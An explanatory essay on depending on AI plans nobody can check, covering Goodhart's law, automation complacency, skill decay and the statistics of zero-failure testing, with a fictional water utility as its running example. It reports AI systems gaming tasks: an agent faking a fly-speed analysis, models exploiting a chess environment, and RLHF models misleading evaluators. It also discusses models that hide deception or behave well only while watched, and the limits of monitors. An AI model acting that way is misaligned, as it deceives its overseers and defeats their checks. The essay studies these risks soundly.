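# Relying on AI plans that no one can check: Goodhart's law, untested success and automation complacency

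## What is an AI plan that no one can check?

People increasingly act on plans that artificial intelligence (AI) produces. A plan here is any AI output that someone carries out to bring about a result, such as a program, a diagnosis, a delivery route or a strategy for a firm. Many plans are easy to check before anyone acts on them. A plan is uncheckable when the people responsible lack the time, skill or tools to assess how it would work. They can then judge it only by whether the results look good. Psychologists and engineers have studied a similar habit in cockpits and control rooms for about five decades, and economists have studied for about as long what happens when a measure stands in for a goal. AI combines the two problems, because a computer can now search a vast number of candidate plans for the one that scores best and give it to people who cannot follow it.

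A city might use an AI system to plan maintenance for its water system. The AI analyzes twenty years of repair records, sensor readings and crew logs, then proposes a new schedule that sets which mains to inspect, which valves to open and close, which pumps to rest, and in what order. The city adopts it, and recorded faults fall by a third over the next year. The engineers can easily read the schedule, which is a list of jobs and dates, but none of them can say why this order of jobs should cause fewer faults than the old one.

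The city is fictional, but its tools are close to real ones. Raleigh Water's *machine learning projects*, in North Carolina, include a model that uses past camera inspections to predict which sewer mains will break, so that crews know where to go first. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney built a similar tool from 20 years of Sydney Water's data. Professor Fang Chen told UTS (2025) that the top 20 per cent of the team's ranking predicts 80 per cent of the failures "that are detected". That qualification matters because a utility wants sound pipes but can count only the failures it detects. Detected failures are therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they want.

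The mechanism of a plan is the chain of causes by which it produces its result. The fictional city knows the result but not the mechanism, and several explanations would produce the same falling line on the chart. The schedule may send crews to weak mains just before they break. It may send crews less often to districts where they record faults only when they drive past, so the count drops while the leaks continue. It may put off slow jobs, such as replacing old mains, in favour of quick ones. Or the schedule may have had no effect, and the count fell because the winter was mild.

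Outcome checking means judging the plan by that line, after the fact. Process checking means examining the plan's steps and reasons before anyone carries it out, including what each job should prevent and whether a simulation of the pipe network supports this. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same work. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a biology laboratory that tested AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. The agent instead copied one fly's data to stand in for all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the scientists at first believed that the agent had succeeded.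 The lead researcher later described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With another batch of flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong number.

Checking outcomes can still be useful. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But aspirin is easier to judge by its results than a maintenance schedule, because it is the same substance every time and its effect shows within the hour. Maintenance schedules vary, and their effects take longer to appear.

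### Four reasons why a check fails

One reason is that nobody can read the model's internal computation. A modern AI model produces its output from a huge array of numbers that training has adjusted, and no programmer wrote the rules those numbers encode. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea of "representational opacity", which means that features inside the model may match no concept people have words for, so nobody can tell how the model accounts for the thing it predicts. If the water engineers looked inside the model, they would find no entry for corrosion. People can still check some plans without understanding the model, just as a driver can check a navigation app's route against a map without understanding the app. Unreadable computation becomes a problem when the only reasons for the plan lie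 inside the model. The engineers can ask for a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, but that text may not reflect what produced the answer.

Checking a plan can also require expertise that the checker lacks. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. Putting a proposed solution back into its equation is a bounded check, which someone who could never have found the solution can do in a minute. Judging whether a long proof holds is an unbounded check, where "verification collapses back into full competence". Unfamiliar and ill-structured problems, where AI help is most tempting, tend to lack a bounded check. At the water utility, a clerk can confirm that no crew has two jobs at once, but judging whether the order of jobs protects the older mains takes someone who knows hydraulics, metals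 and statistics, and the city may not employ anyone who does.

Sometimes every item is easy to check, but there are too many of them. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. The log ran to 7,230 words. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) compares the rate at which decisions arrive for approval (G) with the rate at which a person can properly verify them (H). Review is meaningful while G stays below H, but when G is far above H, people keep approving decisions only as a formality.

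*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives the arithmetic for fixed human capacity. Suppose software can do a share m of the checking at any scale, and people must do the rest. If people have the capacity for a fraction c of their part, the share of output that gets a check is

m + (1 − m) × c.

If m is 0.2 and staff can cover half their load (c = 0.5), the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If output doubles and staffing stays the same, c falls to 0.25 and the checked share to 0.4. The formula does not measure errors in the unchecked part, which may be sound. But better quality does not always make up for greater volume. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), applications to a review agency triple while better screening halves its error rate, and harmful approvals rise by half. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*,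 expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand.

Finally, a plan's effects may appear too late for outcome checking. The average water pipe fails at 53 years old, according to Kushner (2025), writing in the trade press for Itron, which sells products to utilities, though the point here doesn't depend on the exact figure. If the new schedule neglects the old mains, the engineers who approved it will probably have retired before the damage shows. That leaves only process checking, which is also impossible if the plan is unreadable, too difficult or too long.

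### Uncheckable for whom?

"No one can check" is shorthand, because whether a plan can be checked depends on who is checking and when. Humphreys defined opacity in this relative way, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) infers that computing systems are opaque only to particular people, not in themselves. Humphreys also had a stronger notion, essential opacity, for what a person cannot come to know at all, but even there the limits are practical ones of time, money and computing power. *Grounds for trust* (2019) distinguishes two ways a person can be unable to check a justification. They can lack access to its steps, as when a vendor keeps its model secret, or they can have access but be unable to survey all the steps.

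So the water schedule may be checkable for a team with a month and a network simulator but not for the duty engineer with one afternoon. Whether they can check it also depends on which mistake they are looking for. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) first specify an error that the organisation must detect, then ask whether its people could detect it. A claim that a plan is uncheckable should therefore name a person, a deadline, a set of tools and preferably a kind of error.

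Nobody has counted how many plans now in use meet that description. AI companies do publish figures on how much of their own work they delegate, and Bodkin and colleagues collect several. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code. Anthropic put the share of its research and development that its model Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August 2026. Leading here means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the person to understand the work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. All of this evidence is self-reported, and AI laboratories are unusual workplaces. For the wider economy, the second *International AI Safety Report*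 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46 per cent of US workers used general-purpose AI in mid-2025, up from 30 per cent in December 2024. That figure includes minor uses such as polishing an email, so it does not measure how many people rely on plans they cannot check.

### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's law | When people use a proxy to select or optimise, its link to what they want tends to weaken. | A call centre pays bonuses for short calls, and staff start hanging up on difficult customers. |
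| Automation complacency | People monitor an automated system less than its possible failures warrant. | A driver switches on lane-keeping and reads messages on the motorway. |
| Automation bias | People follow a machine's wrong advice, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. | A writer leaves "form" where she meant "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it. |
| Overreliance | People accept wrong AI output when they could have done better by checking or deciding alone. | An experienced cook follows a chatbot's roasting time against his own judgement and serves raw chicken. |
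| Skill decay | People lose an ability through lack of practice. | After years of navigation apps, a driver cannot find the way across her own city. |
| Verification capacity | People can detect a given kind of error without help from the usual automated checker. | A shopkeeper notices that the till has the change wrong. |

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Later writers distinguish four forms of it. In the water case, the proxy is the number of recorded faults.

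Automation bias covers two kinds of mistake. In the definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, missing a problem is an omission error and following bad advice is a commission error. "Overreliance" has had a looser meaning. Parasuraman and Riley used it in 1997 to explain what they meant by the misuse of automation in general. The word is more useful if it applies only when the person could have done better. A patient who follows a wrong diagnosis that she cannot question, and who has no better alternative, is unlucky rather than overreliant. Overreliance on an uncheckable plan therefore mostly means accepting the plan when the old method would have worked better.

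Whether someone is complacent also depends on how much monitoring is required. Definitions vary, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that they generally share three features: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performance suffers as a result. An engineer who samples two jobs in a hundred is not complacent if the risk calls for no more than that.

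The most important distinction is between complacency and lost ability. A complacent engineer doesn't look at the schedule, while one who has lost the ability looks at it but doesn't see what is wrong. More time or a stricter supervisor may cure complacency but will do little for lost ability, which requires training. One way to tell them apart is to plant known errors in a schedule, take away the automated checker, and ask the engineer to find the errors. If she finds errors of a kind that she misses at work, she still has the skill.

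In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied people who supervised a simulated life-support system with the help of an automated aid and could call up the readings needed to verify its diagnoses. People followed wrong diagnoses in three ways. Some did not check all the relevant readings. Some saw that the readings contradicted the aid but sided with it anyway. Others called up the right reading without taking it in, which Manzey and colleagues compare to "looking-but-not-seeing". This last group had lost no skill but failed to pay attention to what they were looking at. A record that an engineer opened a file is therefore weak evidence of whether they checked it.

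### The chain from a good score to a bad dependence

The worry about uncheckable plans is an argument in five links. In the water case it runs as follows.

1. Selection on a proxy: the city chooses the schedule with the fewest recorded faults, and the records drift away from the state of the pipes.
2. Apparent success: the fault count falls, and people conclude that the schedule is good.
3. Less checking: after several good years, engineers stop examining the schedule.
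4. Lost ability: those who could have examined it retire or fall out of practice, and nobody replaces their skill.
5. Continued reliance after failure: mains begin to burst, and the city goes on using the system.

Some writers, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, have described scenarios in which this kind of reliance ends in catastrophe. But each step in such a scenario is a separate claim, and any one may be false. For example, recorded faults may closely track the state of the pipes, in which case the best-scoring schedule is a good one and its apparent success is real. The claim that success leads to less checking has better support. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research suggesting that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that greater accuracy makes the remaining errors rarer, and that human inspectors miss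 rare targets disproportionately often. A utility can still require its staff to check, however well the machine performs.

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge counted the loss of skill among the "ironies of automation". Staff who check less may keep their skills if they practise in some other way, for instance on simulations. Staff can also lose skills without anyone being complacent. In Gan and Gan's mathematical model, managers foresee the loss and still cut back on practice, because a better automated checker makes human skill less valuable for as long as the checker works.

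Some evidence counts against the last link. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, a failure of the aid affected people more strongly than a run of reliable service did, which suggests that people become warier of a machine after seeing it fail. But the participants could still check the aid's diagnoses themselves. A city that no longer employs anyone who can plan maintenance may distrust the system but keep using it.

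The whole chain is less likely to hold than any single link. If, for illustration, each of the five links were 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But harm can occur without all five. A schedule that hides leaks damages the pipes from its first year, whether or not anyone later forgets how to write a better one.

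## Why can the plan that scores best be worse than it looks?

The fictional city picked its maintenance schedule because it was predicted to result in the fewest recorded faults. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that choosing by a proxy, such as recorded faults, can go wrong. In some, the city gets a good plan but overrates it, and in others it gets a plan worse than the one it replaced.

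### The four forms of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the AI simulates ten thousand schedules and ranks them by predicted faults. The simulation is slightly wrong about every schedule, predicting too few faults for some and too many for others. The top schedule is probably a good one whose faults were also underestimated. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form the most fundamental because any inexact metric produces it.

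Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search moves into conditions where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. The AI may have learned from the city's records that longer gaps between inspections save money and cause no extra bursts. But if no main ever went more than three years without an inspection, a schedule with ten-year gaps gets its excellent score from a pattern that may not hold beyond year three. Instruments can also fail at extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limits. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour can change sharply.

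In causal Goodhart, carrying out the plan breaks the link between the measure and the goal. The fault count followed the state of the pipes only while crews were there to record faults, so the schedule that keeps crews away from leaking districts breaks that link. A planner can cause this even with a perfect understanding of the old relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind farm, where enough windmills in one place change the wind speeds that the planners measured beforehand.

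Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with a different goal. The usual example is a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. At the water utility, a contractor whose bonus depends on the fault count could log burst mains as planned work. An AI system can end up in the contractor's position if its training rewarded high scores regardless of how it achieved them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to win against a chess engine. Once the models inferred that they could not win legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win.

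### How much of the best score is luck?

In a simple model of the regressional form, each plan has a true value V, and the AI gives it a score U = V + E, where E is the error. V and E are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An average plan therefore has a true value of 0.

Someone who sees only U has no reason to credit more of it to V than to E, because the two have the same distribution. Their averages at any given score must therefore be equal, and they must add up to U. So the average true value of plans with score U, written E[V | U], is

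E[V | U] = U/2.

The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, and the highest of a thousand averages 3.24. Multiplying by 1.41 gives the winner's expected score, and halving that gives its expected true value. On average, the best of 10 plans scores about 2.18 and has a true value of 1.09, while the best of 1,000 scores about 4.58 and has a true value of 2.29.

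The shortfall has grown from 1.09 to 2.29, so the city that searched harder will be more disappointed, but it will also have a much better plan. It would be making a mistake only if it budgeted for 4.58.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this pattern the optimizer's curse in 2006, in a paper on decision analysis. It requires no bias in any single estimate. Each plan's score in the example is right on average, and the winner's score is too high only because someone picked it for being the highest. The cure is to shrink every score towards the average before relying on it, which is why *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When V and E are normal and average 0, the expected true value is the score multiplied by

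Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances the multiplier is a half.

Shrinking the scores can also change which plan ranks first. Suppose a conventional schedule scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and a radical one scores 4 with an error variance of 4, because nobody has tried anything like it. With Var(V) = 1, the conventional schedule is worth 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and the radical one 4 × 1/5 = 0.8, so the conventional schedule is better despite its lower score. To make this correction, the city must know roughly how wrong the AI tends to be about each kind of plan. It can learn this by comparing past predictions with results, but only for plans similar to those already tried.

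### When does a longer search make the plan worse?

More search always helped in that example, because large errors were about as rare as large true values. Now suppose everything stays the same except that one plan in a thousand also triggers a scoring fault that adds 20 points, perhaps because the simulation treats a missing sensor reading as a perfect one.

| Plans searched | Winning score, normal error only | True value | Winning score, with the rare fault | True value |
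|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.35 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.12 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 14.58 | 0.97 |

A search of ten plans will almost never include one with the fault, but a search of a thousand has a 63 per cent chance of including one, and a faulty plan then wins whatever its merits. The city that searches a thousand plans gets a very high score but a worse schedule than the city that searches ten. With far more than a thousand candidates, the true value of the winning plan would recover somewhat, because the search would be choosing among several equally faulty plans. It would not recover if larger searches kept finding larger faults.

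In that worse case, the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is enormous, it is most likely because one of them is enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider someone who keeps only plans that score above a threshold, and assume that error and true value are independent. They prove that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the remaining plans falls back to that of a plan picked at random. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find only a very weak Goodhart effect when the error is normally distributed.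 When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, they find that score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which are trained on people's choices between answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts followed a roughly normal distribution, which has a light tail. Random strings of text gave an ambiguous result for that model and a roughly normal one for the other. A deliberate search for strings with extreme scores reached only 2.24, against an average of 0.33. These results are mildly reassuring about two small models, but they describe scores, from which the errors can only be inferred. The guarantee for light-tailed errors also requires error and true value to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues expect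 them to be dependent in practice.

A metric can cause harm even without noise, because it can be perfectly accurate about what it covers and still leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled this in 2020, and Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* restates and criticises their model. In the model, the world has several features, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy counts only some of these features. When a search pushes the proxy to its maximum, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, one could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources on a feature that the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

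Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, a true value of x + y, and a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. For the city, x could be a low fault count this year and y the condition of the old mains. The best use of the budget is about 3.32 of each, for a true value of 6.64. A search that maximises x alone ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0. If the city started with 3 of each, the true value falls from 6 to 4.25 while x rises by more than 40 per cent. Shrinking the score doesn't help here, because the score for x is exactly right.

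A plan that interferes with how faults are counted combines both problems. Repairing old mains lowers the fault count slowly and at great cost. Cancelling the patrols that find faults lowers it immediately and saves money, so the plan scores much better than it should. Few schedules written by a human planner would include this trick. A search through millions of schedules is more likely to find one that does, and ranking by fault count would put it near the top.

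### What did experiments on AI models find?

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and treated its scores as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model wrote n answers and they kept the one the proxy scored highest, much as the city picks the top schedule. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself to write answers that the proxy scored highly.

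With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's ordinary ones. More precisely, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For best-of-n sampling, that divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. If a proxy's peak came at the best of 32 answers, for instance, the whole gain would be gone by the best of about 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed its prediction for 60,000.

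Independent, normal noise alone could not have made the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that optimisation produced answers unlike any the proxy had been trained to score. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference to the gap between proxy and gold scores. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gap was almost the same. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour had about the same effect as stopping early.

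These were GPT-3 models, and the "truth" was another model of the same family, which may share mistakes with its proxies. Gao and colleagues also thought their systems were too weak to manipulate a proxy, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could.

When people evaluate a model's answers, optimisation may also make the errors harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common practice of training a model towards answers that people, or a reward model that imitates them, rate highly. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes each to judge whether it was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program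 and could run their own tests on it. Training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because students in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task, from the model before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after training |
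|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But the programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read, so the evaluators relied on tests instead of following the code. In one case, optimising for approval had made the code both less correct and harder to check. The trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but often failed the evaluators' first test.

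A later re-examination considerably weakens the reading results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, listed by the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the reward models never received the passages. The language model received only the opening of each passage, which in 86 to 88 per cent of cases was too little to determine the answer. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and its reward did not distinguish correct answers from persuasive ones. The researchers reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full passages and a prompt to reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose.

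They reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task they found milder faults, including problem descriptions cut short in about a third of cases. The evaluators in the original study did approve more wrong answers from those particular models, but it is now in doubt whether ordinary training produces such models. The correction also suggests that the effect of optimising for approval depends on what information the reward system has. When that system had access to the evidence, optimising for its approval improved the answers. People who approve a plan they cannot check are closer to the reward model that was not given the passage.

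Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger and agree that models in real products have learned to mislead people, though from users' reactions rather than hired evaluators' judgements. Neth likewise cites 2025 work by Williams and colleagues to explain that models become sycophantic and deceptive because users like the results.

### When does optimising a proxy help?

People use test scores, step counts and fault records because what they care about is hard to measure, and they are often better off for it. In one case from Neth's example, a city starts with 2 of each feature and has a true value of 4. If it maximises x and lets y fall to zero, neglecting its old mains completely, its true value still rises to 4.25 because it had so little of y to lose.

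Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition does not distinguish this city from the one that started with 3 of each. Their theorem guarantees harm only if some omitted feature can fall far enough, and here y stops at zero. Neth also objects that their condition excludes any world with a limit to how bad things can get, even though proxies can plainly fail there too. His alternative test, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Where it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Unlike the city that started at 2 and 2, the city that started at 3 and 3 meets this condition, because it already has 6 and no schedule that ruins the mains can be worth more than 4.25.

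Neth also gives a way to decide whether better measurement is worth its cost. Maximising the proxy yields 4.25 and maximising true value yields 6.64, a difference of about 2.4. If inspecting the mains properly would cost more than that, in the same units, maximising the proxy is the better of the two options. In that case, the city with 2 of each should use the proxy, and the city with 3 of each should keep its old schedule.

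How far the search goes also matters. The city with 3 of each has not spent its whole budget, so it can raise x to 3.58 without taking anything from the mains. This brings its true value to 6.58, almost the best possible. After that, each further gain in x reduces y, so the proxy serves a planner well if they stop there. Neth considers the strategy of optimising until things get worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This does not require an exact measure of true value, but someone must be able to tell whether that value is rising or falling. Delayed effects and unrelated events, such as a hard winter, make that difficult.

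Maier and colleagues argue that no proxy will be good enough for general-purpose AI. A model never fully satisfies the objective its developers wrote down, because it has limited capacity, learns from limited data and stops training before it reaches the best possible solution. That objective is itself only a proxy, because nobody can write human preferences out in full. Some discrepancy between what the developers want and what the model learns to do is therefore certain. The paper draws on mathematical results, including those of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, under which further optimisation becomes harmful if the discrepancy has a heavy enough tail. Since nobody can measure that tail, and the discrepancy could grow along any of the many dimensions of human preferences, Maier and colleagues conclude that harm is the plausible default and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

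The first half of this argument is convincing, but it establishes only that a gap exists. The U = V + E example also had a gap, yet more search always produced a better plan. Whether more search makes the plan worse depends on the tail, and an unknown tail could be light as easily as heavy. The appeal to many unmeasured dimensions is somewhat persuasive, given how the search in Neth's example stripped the mains. But the theorems describe optimisation pushed to its limit, developers can stop well short of that, and the few tests by Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails. Disappointment is unavoidable in general-purpose AI, and harm is a real possibility, but nobody has established how likely harm is.

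Maier and colleagues are more convincing when they say that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. Gao and colleagues could plot their turning point because they had a gold score to compare with the proxy. A city that digs up a few dozen mains every year has a rough gold score, and can stop optimizing when that score starts to fall. If the city has only the fault count, its chart will show steady improvement both before and after the turning point.

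## What does a run of good results prove?

Suppose the city's AI system also tells operators when to open and close valves. A valve that closes too fast can send a pressure surge down the main and crack a joint. After 1,000 instructions, nobody has reported any damage. This record puts a likely upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit depends on what share of failures people would have noticed.

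### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a single instruction damages a pipe, and assume for now that operators notice all damage. If the instructions are independent, the chance that n of them in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The usual cut-off is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

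Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

When a run of trials produces no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 instructions without a failure, the bound is 0.3 per cent. At any higher rate, the chance of a run with no failures would be less than 5 per cent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their operations. By this rule, a surgeon who has performed 50 operations without a death could still have a death rate of up to 6 per cent.

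The bound is the worst rate that fits the record, so a best guess would be lower. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give a formula by which someone who starts with no idea of the success rate, and then sees n successes in n trials, should expect the next trial to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,000 successful instructions, the chance that the next one fails would be about 0.1 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism of the rule of three compounds when people combine several bounds. A city that added up separate bounds for its valves, pumps and treatment works would overstate its total risk.

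The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. The city has tried 1,000 valve instructions but only one year of its new maintenance schedule. With n = 1, the equation becomes 1 − p = 0.05, so p = 0.95. After one good year, the failure rate for schedules like this one could still be as high as 95 per cent.

### What if people notice only some of the failures?

A cracked joint may leak underground for years before anyone finds it. If operators notice only a share s of the failures, each instruction adds a failure to the record with probability p × s, and the same derivation gives

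p ≈ 3/(n × s).

If operators notice one failure in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 apparently clean instructions is 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, the instructions would have damaged about 30 pipes. Operators would notice three of them on average, but about one time in twenty they would notice none.

| Share of failures noticed | Upper bound after 1,000 apparently clean trials | Clean trials needed for a bound of 0.3% |
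|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 2,000 |
| 10% | 3% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 30% | 100,000 |

If nobody could notice a failure at all, no number of trials would give a bound.

Vets face the same problem when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain that vets cannot test every animal and that their tests miss some infected ones. They choose a low "design prevalence", the minimum level they assume the infection would reach if present, and calculate how likely their programme would be to miss an infection at that level. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a version of the calculation that also allows for false alarms.

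This works only if the vets know how often their test misses an infected animal, which they can measure by testing animals that another method has confirmed are infected. Few people who rely on AI know how often their own checks miss an error. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task approved about 70 per cent of the trained model's wrong answers, so they noticed about 30 per cent. At that rate, the bound after 1,000 approved answers with no reported error would be 1 per cent.

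*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) gives a limit on how many failures an automated monitor can catch when it tracks an AI agent through a fixed set of records. The share of failing runs it catches is at most its false-alarm rate plus the total variation distance between the records of healthy and failing runs. That distance is 0 when the two sets of records look identical and 1 when they never overlap. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a distance of 0.1, a monitor can catch at most 15 per cent of failures. A better monitor cannot exceed that limit using the same records, but new evidence, such as readings from a pressure sensor on each joint, can raise it.

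### How does a changing AI system break the assumptions?

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that future conditions match past ones, and that people know how many failures they notice.

A thousand instructions count as a thousand tests only if each could fail independently of the others. If they all concern the same 20 stretches of main, and each stretch either tolerates such instructions or doesn't, the city has run only 20 tests, and the bound is about 14 per cent. Updates make this worse, because a fault in a new version of the model can appear in every instruction at once. Using a second AI system to check the first may not help much. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. Reliability rose much less than it would have if the versions had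 failed independently, partly because an input that makes one version fail is often difficult for the others.

A system can start to fail more often when conditions change, even if the system itself stays the same. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a small safety monitor with a fault that can appear only when the input is 50 or more. In ordinary use about one input in 176 is that large, so the fault affects at most 0.6 per cent of inputs. If users began to enter mostly large numbers, the failure rate could rise a hundredfold.

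But AI systems change, and after each update the old record may count for less. Littlewood and Strigini found this problem even in ordinary software, where a repair can introduce a new fault and make the program worse by any amount. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the program for a long time afterwards. If the city's vendor updates the model every month, 1,000 instructions a year are only about 83 per version. Those 83 alone give a bound of 3.6 per cent. The old record still counts for something if each change is small and the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. Retraining a neural network rarely meets those conditions, because it can alter millions of numbers at once.

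A record can also improve because people notice a smaller share of the failures. Suppose developers find that a model sometimes deceives its users, retrain it, and then see fewer incidents. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for general readers, points out that the model may have become more honest or just better at avoiding detection. It calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean for years because he hid his doping so well. It also describes a "King Lear problem", in which an AI system behaves well while people have power over it and differently once they don't, and there is no clean test for how it will behave in the second situation.

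Developers can also weaken a test by repeating it. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that developers may already have calibrated a system to pass a zero-failure test. A system that fails 0.3 per cent of the time has only a 5 per cent chance of passing such a test of 1,000 trials. But if a company tests 20 such versions, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass, and the company can show customers that version's clean record. The city should therefore ask how many versions failed before this one passed.

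### Can testing establish a very low failure rate?

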